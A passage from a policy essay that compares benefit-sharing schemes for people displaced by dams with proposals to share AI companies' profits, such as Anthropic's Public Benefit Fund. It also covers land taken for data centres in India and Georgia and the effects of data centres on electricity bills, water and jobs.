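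The payment also stayed at 600 yuan as incomes rose, falling from about 17 per cent of the average rural income in 2006 to under 3 per cent in 2024. Prices rose by about half over those years, so 600 yuan in 2024 bought what 400 had bought in 2006. A payment linked to electricity sales would have grown many times over. For people who had moved before July 2006, the original 20 years of payments ended on 30 June 2026, and any further payments require a new decision from Beijing.

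### Shares in Nepal

Nepal's hydropower companies let people near a project become part-owners. A company that sells shares to the public generally has to reserve up to 10 per cent of them for residents of the affected area, at the face value of 100 rupees each. Residents must keep the shares for three years before selling.

The idea got its reputation from Chilime, a small hydropower station north of Kathmandu. It began generating in 2003, and in about 2010, after local protests, it sold a tenth of its shares to people in the district. The shares' market price later rose to many times what they had paid, and other villages then demanded shares too.

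Residents have to buy the shares, however, so a household without savings must borrow or go without. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private business, warned in *Local Shares* (2018) that many local investors knew little about the risks. Himalayan hydropower carries many. Upper Tamakoshi, Nepal's largest station, opened in 2021, years late and far over budget after the 2015 earthquake. A family that lost its field to a dam could also lose money on the dam's shares. Because the developer receives the purchase price, villagers help finance the project before they receive any of its income.

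Residents with ten per cent of the votes also have little control over the company when the other shareholders agree. They can still attend the annual meeting and complain, which most displaced people cannot do.

### A trust in Canada and a fund in Lesotho

The most successful of these schemes began after a treaty between two rich countries, Canada and the United States. In the 1960s Canada agreed to build three dams on the upper Columbia River and its tributaries, so that American dams could generate more power and there would be less flooding downstream. The United States gave Canada half of the extra power, and British Columbia sold the first 30 years of Canada's share in advance to pay for construction. The reservoirs displaced about 2,300 people, many of whom thought the provincial government had treated them badly.

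The first part of the sale was due to expire in 1998. Earlier in the decade, local leaders realised that valuable power would soon return to the province and organised to ask for a share of it, which gave them a second chance to bargain, thirty years after the first. In 1995 the province created the Columbia Basin Trust and promised it about C$320 million, most of it to invest in power stations in the region.

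The trust spends its income on things such as housing, childcare, conservation and student grants, and by the 2020s it was distributing tens of millions of dollars a year. It keeps the assets, so later generations benefit as well. Its 12 directors all live in the basin, and local governments and the Ktunaxa Nation Council, an Indigenous government, nominate half of them.

The trust has made the region better off, but it does much less for the people who moved. A farmer who was 50 when the Arrow Lakes reservoir filled in 1968 would have been 77 when the trust was founded, and the trust doesn't pay displaced people individually. The Sinixt, whose territory lay under that reservoir, had no seat on the board, because Canada had declared them extinct in 1956. Its Supreme Court recognised in 2021 that they still exist.

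Lesotho shows that an early start isn't enough. Under a 1986 treaty, it sends water to South Africa's industrial heartland. South Africa agreed to pay Lesotho 56 per cent of what it expected to save by not pumping water from its own side of the border. Lesotho put royalties into a revenue fund for development in the early 1990s, before the reservoir behind the Katse Dam began to fill in 1995.

Politicians controlled the fund and spent much of it on roads and small dams that employed people for short periods. Critics complained of poor construction and of jobs for party supporters. The World Bank pressed for changes, and in 1999 the government replaced the fund with one meant to give communities more say. The royalty worked well between the two countries but failed between the capital and the highland villages, which had no part in choosing the projects.

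| Scheme | Source of money | Who receives it | Who decides | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil's royalty | 7 per cent of the value of hydropower | Mostly municipal governments | Mayors and state governors | At least 5 years after Tucuruí filled |
| China's yearly payment | Surcharge on electricity | Displaced rural people, 600 yuan each | Central government | Up to nearly 50 years after the move |
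| Nepal's local shares | Company profits, after residents buy in | Residents who can afford shares | Majority shareholders | About 7 years after Chilime opened |
| Columbia Basin Trust | Provincial money invested in power stations | Everyone in the region, through grants and services | Board of residents | 27 years after Arrow Lakes filled |
| Lesotho's revenue fund | Royalties on water sold to South Africa | Villages, through public works | National politicians | Before Katse filled |

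### The Windfall Clause

AI researchers were discussing similar schemes before any AI company had large profits to share. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. Companies were meant to sign early, because a company that thinks such profits unlikely loses little by promising to share them and gains some goodwill. Once the profits arrive, it has a strong reason to refuse.

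The obligation would depend on a company's profits as a share of world output. In the paper's illustration, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that. If world output is about $100 trillion, a company with annual profits of $2 trillion would pay nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion and $200 billion on the last $1 trillion, or $209 billion in all. Apple, which made a profit of about $112 billion in its 2025 financial year, would have owed roughly $0.1 billion.

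No leading AI company signed the clause. The closest thing to it was OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, which OpenAI gave up in 2025. Even if every company signed, AI could put a great many people out of work while competition holds profits down, and then nobody would owe anything. Companies can also use accounting to move profits around, and the clause would give them a strong reason to.

### Public stakes in AI companies

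OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would work more like a national pension fund. It would hold diversified long-term investments in AI companies and businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens, including those who own no shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) points out that the paper leaves the difficult part, the financing, to be worked out.

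The money could come from the companies' own shares. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes a reported offer to donate 1 to 5 per cent of OpenAI, so that taxpayers would not have to pay for the fund. Company and White House officials had discussed the idea for more than a year. The talks were still at an early stage in July, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Investors then valued OpenAI at $850 billion, so the offer would be worth $8.5 billion to $42.5 billion, or $25 to $124 for each of about 342 million US residents.

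Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would go much further and give the public half of the largest AI companies, a stake he values at $7 trillion. That is about $20,000 per US resident, or $800 a year if the fund pays out 4 per cent of its value annually. At recent valuations, half of OpenAI and Anthropic would be worth only about $1.1 trillion, or $3,300 per resident. The $7 trillion figure must therefore include much bigger technology firms or assume a lot of future growth.

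President Trump has also said he wants Americans to own part of the AI companies, and his administration has already taken stakes in Intel and IBM. But Stan (2026) noted in June, in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, that neither Trump's plan nor Sanders's had a legal mechanism.

### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

In October, Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it would commit 5 per cent of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board could add 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value. The fund might make large donations to charities or pay "specific populations" directly. One problem Anthropic said the fund could address is AI making workers' jobs less secure.

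A month later the company went public, and its final prospectus contains firmer terms. 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026), a Japanese account of the prospectus, reports that Anthropic has already transferred the 5 per cent, or 846,840,960 shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83. The first milestone for adding more is a share price of $124.50. That is 50 per cent above the offer price, and each later milestone is 50 per cent above the one before. The price must close above the milestone on at least 90 of 120 consecutive trading days. Even when a milestone is met, the board may contribute less than 2 per cent, or nothing.

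Technology companies often give their executives more shares as the company's value rises, and Anthropic presents the fund as doing the same for the public. This is a sensible design for a promise about an unknown future, because the company gives most when it can most afford to. But unlike a royalty, a shareholding is diluted when the company issues new shares, which makes the fund less generous than it looks. Anthropic sold about 1.4 billion new shares in its offering and a private sale alongside it, according to Anthropic (2026), so the fund's holding is now probably nearer 4.5 per cent of the company than 5.

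Anthropic owns the fund outright, so the shares have moved from the company to its subsidiary. No one outside has a claim on them until the fund gives them away or sells them and gives away the money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that this class of share carries no votes on general matters. Whoever buys the shares from the fund, however, will generally receive ordinary voting shares.

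For now, Anthropic's board decides on payouts. After it approves rules for the fund, four managers will take over: Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president; their co-founder Jack Clark; and Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a health charity. Shah also chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). That trust provides some check on the founders. But all four managers have senior roles at Anthropic or the trust, and none represents the workers the fund might help. The Columbia Basin Trust, by contrast, gives half its nominations to local governments and an Indigenous council. Lesotho's fund shows what can happen when the people in charge don't answer to the villages.

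The legal form also leaves the managers a lot of freedom. An American private foundation has to pay out at least 5 per cent of its endowment each year. A limited liability company like Anthropic's fund has no such duty and has to disclose less, as Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) explain in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. A decent reason for choosing this form is that it can pay individuals in ways that a charity can't. But in their report the accounting scholar Brian Mittendorf called the October announcement more an intention to act later than an act. The share transfer answers part of that criticism, and making payments would answer the rest.

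Anthropic says that about 20 per cent of its shares will go to the public good. That includes its co-founders' pledges to give away 80 per cent of their own holdings, worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). It also includes shares that employees promise to charity and the company matches, a scheme that about half the staff had joined. The founders' pledges are larger than the fund, but according to the prospectus they are voluntary and revocable.

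| Scheme | Source of money | Rule for payment | Who controls it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Company profits | Rising percentage above 0.1 per cent of world output | Left to the contract | Not adopted |
| OpenAI's wealth fund | Undecided; perhaps donated shares | Returns paid to citizens | Presumably the US government | Proposal |
| Sanders's bill | Half of the largest AI companies | Public shares in the returns | US government | Bill |
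| Anthropic's fund | 5 per cent of Anthropic, perhaps more later | None yet | Anthropic's board, then four managers | Shares transferred |

### What it comes to for each person

When investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, a 5 per cent stake was worth about $48 billion. Divided equally among US residents, that would be a one-time payment of roughly $140 each. A fund designed to last, paying out 4 per cent a year, would give each resident less than $6 a year. Divided among everyone in the world, the whole $48 billion would come to about $6 each.

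These numbers have since grown with the company's stock market value. Each US resident's part would be $206 at the offer price and $220 at the 20 November closing price of $88.91. The table shows what happens if the price passes further milestones, on three generous assumptions: that the board contributes the full 2 per cent each time, that the fund gives nothing away in the meantime, and that the company issues no new shares.

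| Share price | Value of company, $ trillion | Fund's stake | Value of fund, $ billion | Per US resident, once | Per US resident, yearly at 4 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00 | 1.4 | 5% | 70 | $206 | $8 |
| $124.50 | 2.1 | 7% | 148 | $432 | $17 |
| $186.75 | 3.2 | 9% | 285 | $832 | $33 |
| $420.19 | 7.1 | 13% | 925 | $2,705 | $108 |

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, and in 2025 the dividend was $1,000. Anthropic's fund would need about $8.5 trillion to pay every American that much each year, if it paid out 4 per cent of its value annually. Even with the extra contributions, the company would have to be worth around $40 trillion for the fund to reach that size, which is more than the United States produces in a year.

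The largest omission from these sums is probably what people gain from using AI, such as a free medical explanation at midnight or a cheaper insurance policy, which share prices don't include. The sums also leave out the taxes governments will collect from the companies, their staff and their customers, and they cover only one company, Anthropic. But they could also be too high, because a fund that sold $70 billion of shares quickly would push the price down, and share prices in a new industry can fall a long way even without such a sale.

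Dividing the money equally also hides the most important choice, whom to pay. If the fund paid only the 6 million vulnerable American workers whom Manning and Aguirre identified, each would get about $11,700 once, or $470 a year. The single payment could cover a serious training course and some wage insurance. It still wouldn't make up for losing a career, since studies of mass layoffs find that workers typically lose more than a year's pay even when the economy is strong.

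That is an argument for targeting payments. The Chinese scheme could do this because the government knew who had moved, but it is hard to identify who has lost a job to AI. Equal payments avoid that problem but spread the money too thinly to compensate anyone.

### Objections to public ownership

A government that owns part of a company also regulates it. If delaying a dangerous model would cut the value of the public's shares, officials have a reason not to delay it. With a 5 per cent stake worth $40 billion, the temptation is small because the federal budget is around $7 trillion. It would be much stronger if the government owned half of the industry and sent every voter a yearly cheque. A president could also use the votes attached to the public's shares to punish a company for its politics. Non-voting shares would remove that direct threat, but not the conflict of interest over regulation.

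Norway addresses both worries by restricting what its oil fund can own. The fund buys shares only abroad and holds no more than 10 per cent of the voting shares in almost any listed company. OpenAI's proposed diversified fund is closer to this approach than to Sanders's bill. Diversification also protects the public if today's AI companies turn out to be poor investments, as early companies in a new technology often do.

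Price is another problem for Sanders's bill. If the government pays the market value for half of the companies, it spends $7 trillion to get $7 trillion of shares, and gains only if the price rises afterwards. If it pays nothing, the owners will sue, because the US constitution requires compensation when the government takes property. Investors who expect a second taking would also put less money into future ventures. Supporters could answer that taxes also take property, and that AI companies trained their models on the public's writing without paying for most of it. That is a reasonable moral claim on the profits, but it doesn't establish how much the claim is worth.

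A simpler objection is that the public already has a share. The federal tax on company profits gives the Treasury 21 cents of each dollar of taxable profit. A 5 per cent stake would add about 4 cents, from the remaining 79. Raising the tax rate by five points would bring in slightly more, from every company that makes a profit, without the government owning any shares.

The best reply is that a tax collects nothing until the company reports a taxable profit. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.2 billion for the first half of 2026, but its shares were still valuable because investors expected profits later. If the public owns shares now, it can sell them or borrow against them while the job losses are happening. A future Congress could also cut the tax more easily than it could take back shares that people hold in their own names.

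Shares in a government fund are less secure. In 2016 Alaska's governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend to help close a budget deficit, and the state's Supreme Court ruled the next year that the dividend needs approval like any other spending. Alaskans still receive one every year, and it is popular. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022) that the dividend had no effect on total employment, though more people worked part-time. But a dividend of one or two thousand dollars is too small to show much about what people would do with an income they could live on.

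### People outside the United States

Most of these plans are limited to the United States. OpenAI's paper refers to citizens, and Trump and Sanders both speak of Americans. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that Elon Musk has promised "every kid in America" one share of SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, next year. This fits badly with missions that mention all of humanity, since about 96 per cent of people live outside the United States.

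The Windfall Clause was meant to benefit the whole world, and Anthropic's fund has no stated limit by country. Its money would go furthest in poor countries. If the fund paid out 4 per cent a year, it could give about 2.8 million households $1,000 each every year. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Dennis Egger, Johannes Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) estimates that when poor households in Kenya received about that much, every dollar raised output in the area by about $2.50. GiveDirectly, a charity that makes such payments, is already preparing for donations from newly rich AI staff. Pollard reports that the charity has secured investments for a supply chain that could provide many more people with the mobile phones they need to receive its payments.

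Those would be gifts to the poorest rather than a share for the people who lose out. A customer-support worker in Manila whose American client switches to AI probably isn't among the poorest, so they might get nothing from either kind of scheme.

Governments have shared the income from dams across borders. The United States gives Canada half of the extra power from the Columbia, and South Africa pays Lesotho for its water. In both cases the upstream country could have refused, because it controlled a river that its richer neighbour wanted. The Philippines has no such hold over a company in Ohio that stops buying its services. It can tax the AI that its own businesses use, but that money would come from Filipino customers rather than the foreign firms that saved on wages. Large countries have more to bargain with, since an AI company that wants hundreds of millions of Indian users needs India's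 permission to operate there. India could ask for shares in return, as Nepal's villages did.

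## Land, power and water for data centres

India also has land that AI companies want. Data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, need sites close to power lines, water and internet cables. But Indian states are competing to offer companies cheap land, tax breaks and subsidised electricity instead of asking for a share of the income. Some of the land comes from farmers, so in this case AI causes development-induced displacement in the original sense.

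### Two villages in Telangana

The most detailed Indian study is *Just AI, Just Land* (2026) by the Digital Empowerment Foundation, a charity that works on access to technology. The foundation's researchers visited two villages near Hyderabad, the capital of the southern state of Telangana. Mekaguda is near a Microsoft data centre and Begarikancha is next to an Amazon one. They held ten interviews and six group discussions, which is enough to learn how people lost land but not how many did.

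One farmer reported receiving 770,000 rupees (about $8,000) for land that the government then passed on for more than 10 million (Kanjilal, Singh and Dangwal, 2026). This is plausible, since Microsoft paid about 14 million rupees an acre at one nearby site and 40 million at another, according to Land Conflict Watch, an Indian research group.

Part of the gap may come from timing, because land prices in the area have risen five- or sixfold in two years. A state that bought early and sold late would make a large profit even if it had paid a fair price. But a local Communist Party official told the researchers that an acre elsewhere now costs at least 1 million rupees, so the payment for one acre would buy less than four-fifths of an acre there.

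Some of these farmers may have lost their fields to Pharma City, years before an AI company wanted the land. The state launched Pharma City, a huge zone for drug companies, in 2017, and Deccan Chronicle reports that the lowest rate it paid for land there was also 770,000 rupees an acre.

Families on "assigned" land were the worst affected. The government had given this land to landless people, mostly from lower castes and tribes, who can't legally sell it. People who had farmed for decades without papers were also in a weak position, as such farmers were at many dams.

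Microsoft planned to invest 150 billion rupees in the Hyderabad region over 15 years, and the design for Mekaguda includes 180 jobs. Residents complained in The News Minute that people with professional degrees were working at the data centres as guards or cleaners. One trained engineer works as a guard at a data centre and is suing for fair compensation for his land.

Some of the harm residents feared has not happened so far. The researchers heard of no increase in power cuts and no immediate shortage of water, although groundwater in the district fell by about 1.5 metres in 2025. They could not tell whether the data centre had polluted the local lake, because there are factories nearby.

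Residents of Mekaguda objected in 2022, but officials upheld the purchase because they considered the project to be for public use. The next year, 57 residents went to the state's High Court, accusing Microsoft of occupying land beyond its boundary and dumping waste in the lake. Microsoft's consultants had expected the data centre to be finished in 2025, and in September of that year the court had still not ruled.

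### Better terms in Andhra Pradesh

In the neighbouring state of Andhra Pradesh, Google and its Indian partners are building a $15 billion group of data centres near the port of Visakhapatnam. The state plans to hand over 309 acres at one of the sites, the village of Tarluvada. In the 1970s, the state gave about 110 of those acres to landless Dalits, members of the castes that other Hindus once treated as untouchable.

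The Business Standard's *Giant data centre over land belonging to Dalits sparking protests* reports a much better offer than the one in Telangana. Farmers get 5 million rupees an acre, two and a half times the official rate, plus a job with a contractor, a shop and a small plot for a house.

Pyla Kondamma, who grew cashews and mangoes in Tarluvada, told BehanBox, an Indian news site, that her land earned about 80,000 rupees an acre each year after expenses. The payment for an acre is worth more than 60 years of that income. In a bank account at 5 per cent, it would earn 250,000 rupees a year in interest. The price looks generous by this comparison, though the income figure may leave out food that families grew for themselves, and many people can't keep a large sum untouched.

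People who farm there without appearing in official records do worse, receiving 1 million rupees an acre, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AP Government Starts Paying Farmers Providing Land for Google Data Centre*. If that is the final sum, the interest on it would be 50,000 rupees a year, well below Kondamma's earnings from an acre.

Paying everyone at Tarluvada the full rate would cost about $17 million, roughly 0.1 per cent of the planned investment. At Itaparica in Brazil, resettlement cost almost as much as the power station. Doubling every payment would therefore add little to the cost of Google's project, but would often add a lot to the cost of a dam.

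More than 60 per cent of the farmers had submitted consent documents by the time of the Deccan Chronicle report, but others, including some Dalit women, were refusing to sell. The village head said brokers had offered 11.5 million rupees an acre, more than twice the state's price. The local legislator accused middlemen of making false promises, so it's hard to know whether anybody would have paid that much.

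Objecting is difficult even for people who know their rights. BehanBox's *Distributing Land Like Candy* (2026) explains that Andhra Pradesh has exempted industrial corridors from the consent and impact assessment rules in India's 2013 land law. State agencies also need not apply those rules when they transfer land they already hold. Researchers told BehanBox that they knew of no social impact assessment for any data centre planned or under construction in India. The Human Rights Forum, a campaign group, found that Andhra Pradesh's environmental authority approved the Tarluvada site nine days after receiving the application. When a video of women refusing to give up their land spread online, Meta restricted it, citing orders under India's information technology law.

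### A power line in Georgia

Some people lose land because of data centres they don't live near. Georgia Power, the main electricity company in the American state of Georgia, plans a 35-mile high-voltage line south-west of Atlanta. Fortune (2026) reports that the line will cross more than 330 properties and require demolishing nearly 30 homes. An earlier WSB-TV report, *New Georgia Power lines could affect hundreds of properties*, put the number of homes at 21.

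Georgia Power's project web page, *Ashley Park*, tells residents that the power line isn't for any specific customer. CBS News' *Georgia family says they're forced to sell home* reports the company's estimate that 70 to 80 per cent of the line's power will help serve data centres. Both can be true, because several data centres would share the line. In 2022 the company planned to build 50 miles of new high-voltage routes across the state in ten years. Three years later it planned 1,065 miles, and a lawyer quoted in The Macon Melody's *Georgia Power has a massive plan for new power lines* said that only the demand from data centres had changed.

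The company's spokesperson called its first offer "125% over fair market value". For a house worth $400,000, that could mean $500,000 or, read literally, $900,000. Cynthia Van Epps, who refuses to sell, calls her offer a "lowball", which suggests the smaller figure. She says the money wouldn't buy a similar home nearby, and she expects the new line to run about 12 feet from her bedroom window. Another family would lose a third of its two acres and wants the company to buy the whole property.

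Owners can bargain over the price but can't simply refuse to sell, because Georgia law allows a utility to take land for a fee through eminent domain (compulsory purchase). In AJC's *The data center boom is transforming Georgia* (2026), one utility says it uses that power in less than 1 per cent of its land deals. The other owners may still have sold unwillingly, because they knew the utility could go to court.

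Publicity gave one family some leverage. A woman's video about losing her childhood home drew more than 3.7 million views within days, and a candidate for lieutenant governor visited her. State legislators could change the rules, but they don't meet in full session until January 2027, and Georgia Power plans to start clearing land in the first three months of that year.

Residents of a housing estate in Johor state, Malaysia, kept their homes but lived 400 metres from a data centre construction site. Resilience's *Malaysia's AI boom is leaving communities and endangered wildlife displaced* (2026) describes what was reportedly the country's first public protest against a data centre, in February. About 50 people demanded compensation for possible harm to their health and an end to the dust. The property developer that had sold some of the land gave four residents' associations 80,000 ringgit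 (nearly $20,000) for medical costs and higher bills. A member of the state assembly later conceded that data centres shouldn't be built "too close to residential areas".

### How the numbers compare with dams

Data centres have displaced very few people compared with dams. If the rest of Georgia Power's 1,065 miles destroyed homes at the same rate as these 35, the total would be about 900 homes, or perhaps 2,300 people. The World Bank's average for a single new large dam is 13,000 people. The Georgia estimate is probably too high, because much of the state is less densely populated than Atlanta's suburbs.

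The largest demolition that BehanBox links to a data centre destroyed 504 homes in Jai Bhim Nagar, a Dalit settlement, before a planned expansion. The timing doesn't prove that the data centre was the reason. If each of India's 278 data centres had displaced 504 households of five people, the total would be about 700,000, less than 2 per cent of the 40 million people whom Indian dams may have displaced. The true number must be far smaller, because many data centres occupy ordinary buildings in cities.

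These totals leave out livelihood displacement, which nobody is counting. Data centres could also displace more people indirectly if governments build dams or open mines to power them. Even if few families are affected, that doesn't help a family in Tarluvada that loses its trees. The small numbers also make the failures harder to excuse, because treating these people well would cost so little.

### Who pays for the electricity

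Far more people could lose a little money through higher electricity bills. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, and customers share it. The table shows a hypothetical grid that costs 1,000 a year and whose customers use 100 units of power. A data centre then needs another 25 units.

| Situation | Fixed cost | Units sold | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0 |
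| Data centre uses spare capacity | 1,000 | 125 | 8.0 |
| Utility has to build more, costing 400 | 1,400 | 125 | 11.2 |
| Utility builds, but the data centre never comes | 1,400 | 100 | 14.0 |

A data centre can raise or lower electricity bills, and studies have found both results. Ryan Wiser, Eric O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States*, found that between 2019 and 2024 prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more. Many of those states probably had spare capacity.

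Evidence from the grid that serves 13 eastern and midwestern states, including Virginia and Ohio, suggests the opposite. The grid's operator holds auctions to pay power stations for being available. In 2025 Monitoring Analytics, the firm that watches this market for abuses, calculated that existing and expected data centres accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of one year's auction. That is about $140 for each of the 65 million people the grid serves, though businesses pay part of it. Some of the $9.3 billion was for data centres that had not been built and might never be.

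The two findings cover different periods, and supply was much tighter in the second. Data centres probably did little to raise most household bills before 2025, but they are now raising some of them. Virginia has more data centres than any other state. *Data Centers in Virginia* (JLARC, 2024), a report by the state legislature's research staff, forecast that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, after inflation. It also found that data centres were then paying their full share of the grid's costs. The increase would come from having to build so much expensive new infrastructure.

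In 2025, staff at Georgia's state regulator warned that Georgia Power's plans to build power stations could add $20 or more a month to a household's bill. The company forecast that revenue from data centres would instead hold bills down by about $8.50 a month. Nobody can check either forecast yet because the company has frozen its basic rates for three years.

### Water

US data centres used about 66 billion litres of water directly in 2023, according to the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Arman Shehabi and colleagues). That is less than the country's public water systems supply in half a day. The power stations supplying the data centres used roughly 12 times as much. Demand has grown a lot since then, but water is still mostly a local problem. JLARC found that most data centres in Virginia used no more water than a large office building, while a few used far more.

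In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the water supply in 2021. Residents learned this only after the city went to court to keep the figure from a newspaper. Google agreed to pay about $28.5 million for improvements to the water system, so Google's customers bore that cost rather than residents.

Water figures for data centres in India are too unreliable to use. The Digital Empowerment Foundation's presentation of the Telangana study gives about 2.6 million litres a year for each megawatt of capacity, while the foundation's *Data, Land & Livelihood* (2026), a set of factsheets from the same project, gives about 26 million.

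### Jobs and taxes

Data centres provide few permanent jobs for their cost. JLARC found that a typical data centre in Virginia employs about 50 people full-time, around half of them contractors, although about 1,500 may work on the site at the height of construction. In The Siasat Daily's *Activists raise alarm over ‘Google-Adani’ data center in AP*, opponents of the Visakhapatnam project cite Google's report that the company's two data centres in one Virginia county employ 400 people.

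The best evidence of local gains also comes from Virginia. JLARC estimated that the industry supports 74,000 jobs there, including those at suppliers, but most depend on continued building, and many would disappear if it slowed. In the five areas with the most established industry, data centres supplied from less than 1 per cent to 31 per cent of local government revenue. At the upper end, this pays for substantial school spending or lower taxes on homes.

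Virginia gave up about $930 million in 2023 by exempting data centres from sales tax, or about $12,500 for each of the 74,000 jobs attributed to the industry. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many companies would have come anyway. JLARC, Virginia's legislative auditor, estimated in 2019 that 90 per cent of the investment would have gone elsewhere without the exemption, while Georgia's auditors estimated that about 70 per cent of their state's investment would have come without one. Both estimates rest heavily on judgement, and companies have a strong incentive to say they need the exemption.

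Georgia's legislature voted in 2024 to suspend its tax exemption for data centres, but the governor vetoed the bill, according to The Macon Melody's *Can Georgia Power use eminent domain for private purposes?* A state that ends its tax break alone may lose investment to its neighbours. If all states ended theirs together, most of the data centres would presumably still get built, and governments would keep the tax revenue. India's central government has instead offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047.

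### What the companies have offered to pay

In *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (January 2026), Microsoft promised American communities that it would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the cost of serving it, would not seek cuts in local property tax, and would return more water than it uses. In *Covering electricity price increases from our data centers*, published the next month, Anthropic offered to pay the whole cost of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres and to compensate for any rise in local electricity prices that its demand causes. For capacity it rents in other companies' data centres, it promised only to look for ways to do the same.

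These offers go further than anything the companies have promised workers, and they cost little compared with the chips. But neither covers people who lose land. A small electricity surcharge like China's would be affordable for data centres. A data centre that draws 1 gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so a surcharge of a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour would raise about $8.8 million a year, or about $26,500 for each of the 330 properties along the Georgia line.

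Promises about electricity are also easier to enforce than most, because regulators approve what utilities charge. Ohio's regulator ruled in July 2025 that new large data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they ask for, for up to 12 years, whether they use it or not. This protects other customers from the risk in the last row of the table. Developers had asked AEP Ohio for about 30 gigawatts before the rule, but reduced their requests to 13 gigawatts once they had to commit money.

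## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

A farmer in Tarluvada who gives up an orchard for a data centre suffers much the same loss as a farmer who lost land to the Hirakud dam. Most people who lose from AI will lose pay or prospects instead of land, so the comparison with dams fits their situation better in some respects than in others.

### Finding the people who lose

Indian governments didn't pay the people harmed by dams enough, even though geography made them easy to find. Duflo and Pande argued that if compensation fails even in this easy case, the harm from other public policies is probably harder to put right than people assume. AI looks like a harder case because its losers are scattered across occupations and countries, and some of those countries can't tax the profits.

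But people whose losses are scattered, though hard to compensate one by one, may be easier to insure together, as long as voters set up the insurance before they find out who will need it. A farmer downstream of a dam knew that the reservoir would never cover his fields, so he had no selfish reason to support generous terms for the people in the valley. An accountant today doesn't know whether AI will make her richer or put her out of work, so she has a reason to want insurance. Unemployment insurance and public pensions are popular partly because nearly everyone can imagine needing them. Ravi Kanbur pointed out that a general safety net also doesn't require a list of victims.

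### Whether anybody forces the loss

Governments use the law to take land for dams, but no official orders a clerk to stop working when AI can do the job. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who lose to a competitor have no right to protection unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. If they had such a right, a baker who attracted customers by buying a better oven would owe money to the bakers who lost them.

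The distinction between being forced out and being outcompeted matters less to the person who loses. Nobody made Britain's handloom weavers give up their looms when factories began to weave by machine, but hundreds of thousands kept working for less than half their old pay. The distinction does change who owes them something. A government that takes a field owes the owner its price, whereas a weaver or clerk who loses income to a machine has a claim mainly on the public, which gets cheaper cloth or insurance and can tax the profits.

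### Speed, repetition and going back

A dam usually displaces a family once. Exceptions include Singrauli in central India, where families who moved for the Rihand Dam around 1960 later had to move again for coal mines and power stations. With AI, repeated displacement could become normal, because the models keep improving. A bookkeeper who retrains as a paralegal may find a few years later that AI does that job too.

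Repetition gives the people who lose out one advantage. Once the reservoir at Itaparica had filled, Brazil's power company had little more to gain from the farmers. But AI companies will need permits, customers and investors for as long as they exist, so breaking a promise could hurt them more.

Families near a dam often have years of warning, but the warning can also hurt them. Duflo and Pande note that land prices and investment often fall as soon as a government plans a dam, and that the compensation rarely allows for this. With AI, the pace of change probably matters more than the warning. Suppose people work for 40 years and an occupation has equal numbers of every age. One worker in 40 retires each year, so if employers hired nobody, the occupation could shrink by half in 20 years without anybody losing a job. Young people would still suffer, because they couldn't enter the occupation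 during that time. If employers cut it by half in five years, retirements would cover only a quarter of the cuts.

The displacement caused by a dam is almost, but not quite, impossible to reverse. In 2024, while a non-profit corporation was removing four dams on the Klamath River in the western United States, California announced that it would return about 2,800 acres to the Shasta Indian Nation, whose ancestors had lost the land a century earlier. A company can switch off an AI system in an afternoon, but rebuilding a department it had closed would be much harder, and nobody can recall a model that a developer has published for anyone to download.

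### Who can say no

When a ministry decides to build a dam, people who object know where to protest. But thousands of employers decide separately to use AI, so no single decision is worth blockading. The loss of leverage could also be much wider if AI came to do most work.

Some workers can still refuse. In 2023 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days, and the agreement that ended the strike barred studios from requiring them to use AI. Most clerks have no such union, but they can vote, which few handloom weavers could. Before 1832 fewer than one British man in ten had the vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain together (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*).

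### Cheap services and copied knowledge

The strongest case that people will fare better with AI than they did with dams starts from AI's wider reach and from evidence that buyers usually get most of the value of a new technology. AI can reach anyone with a phone and a connection, whereas a dam's water can reach only the land its canals cover.

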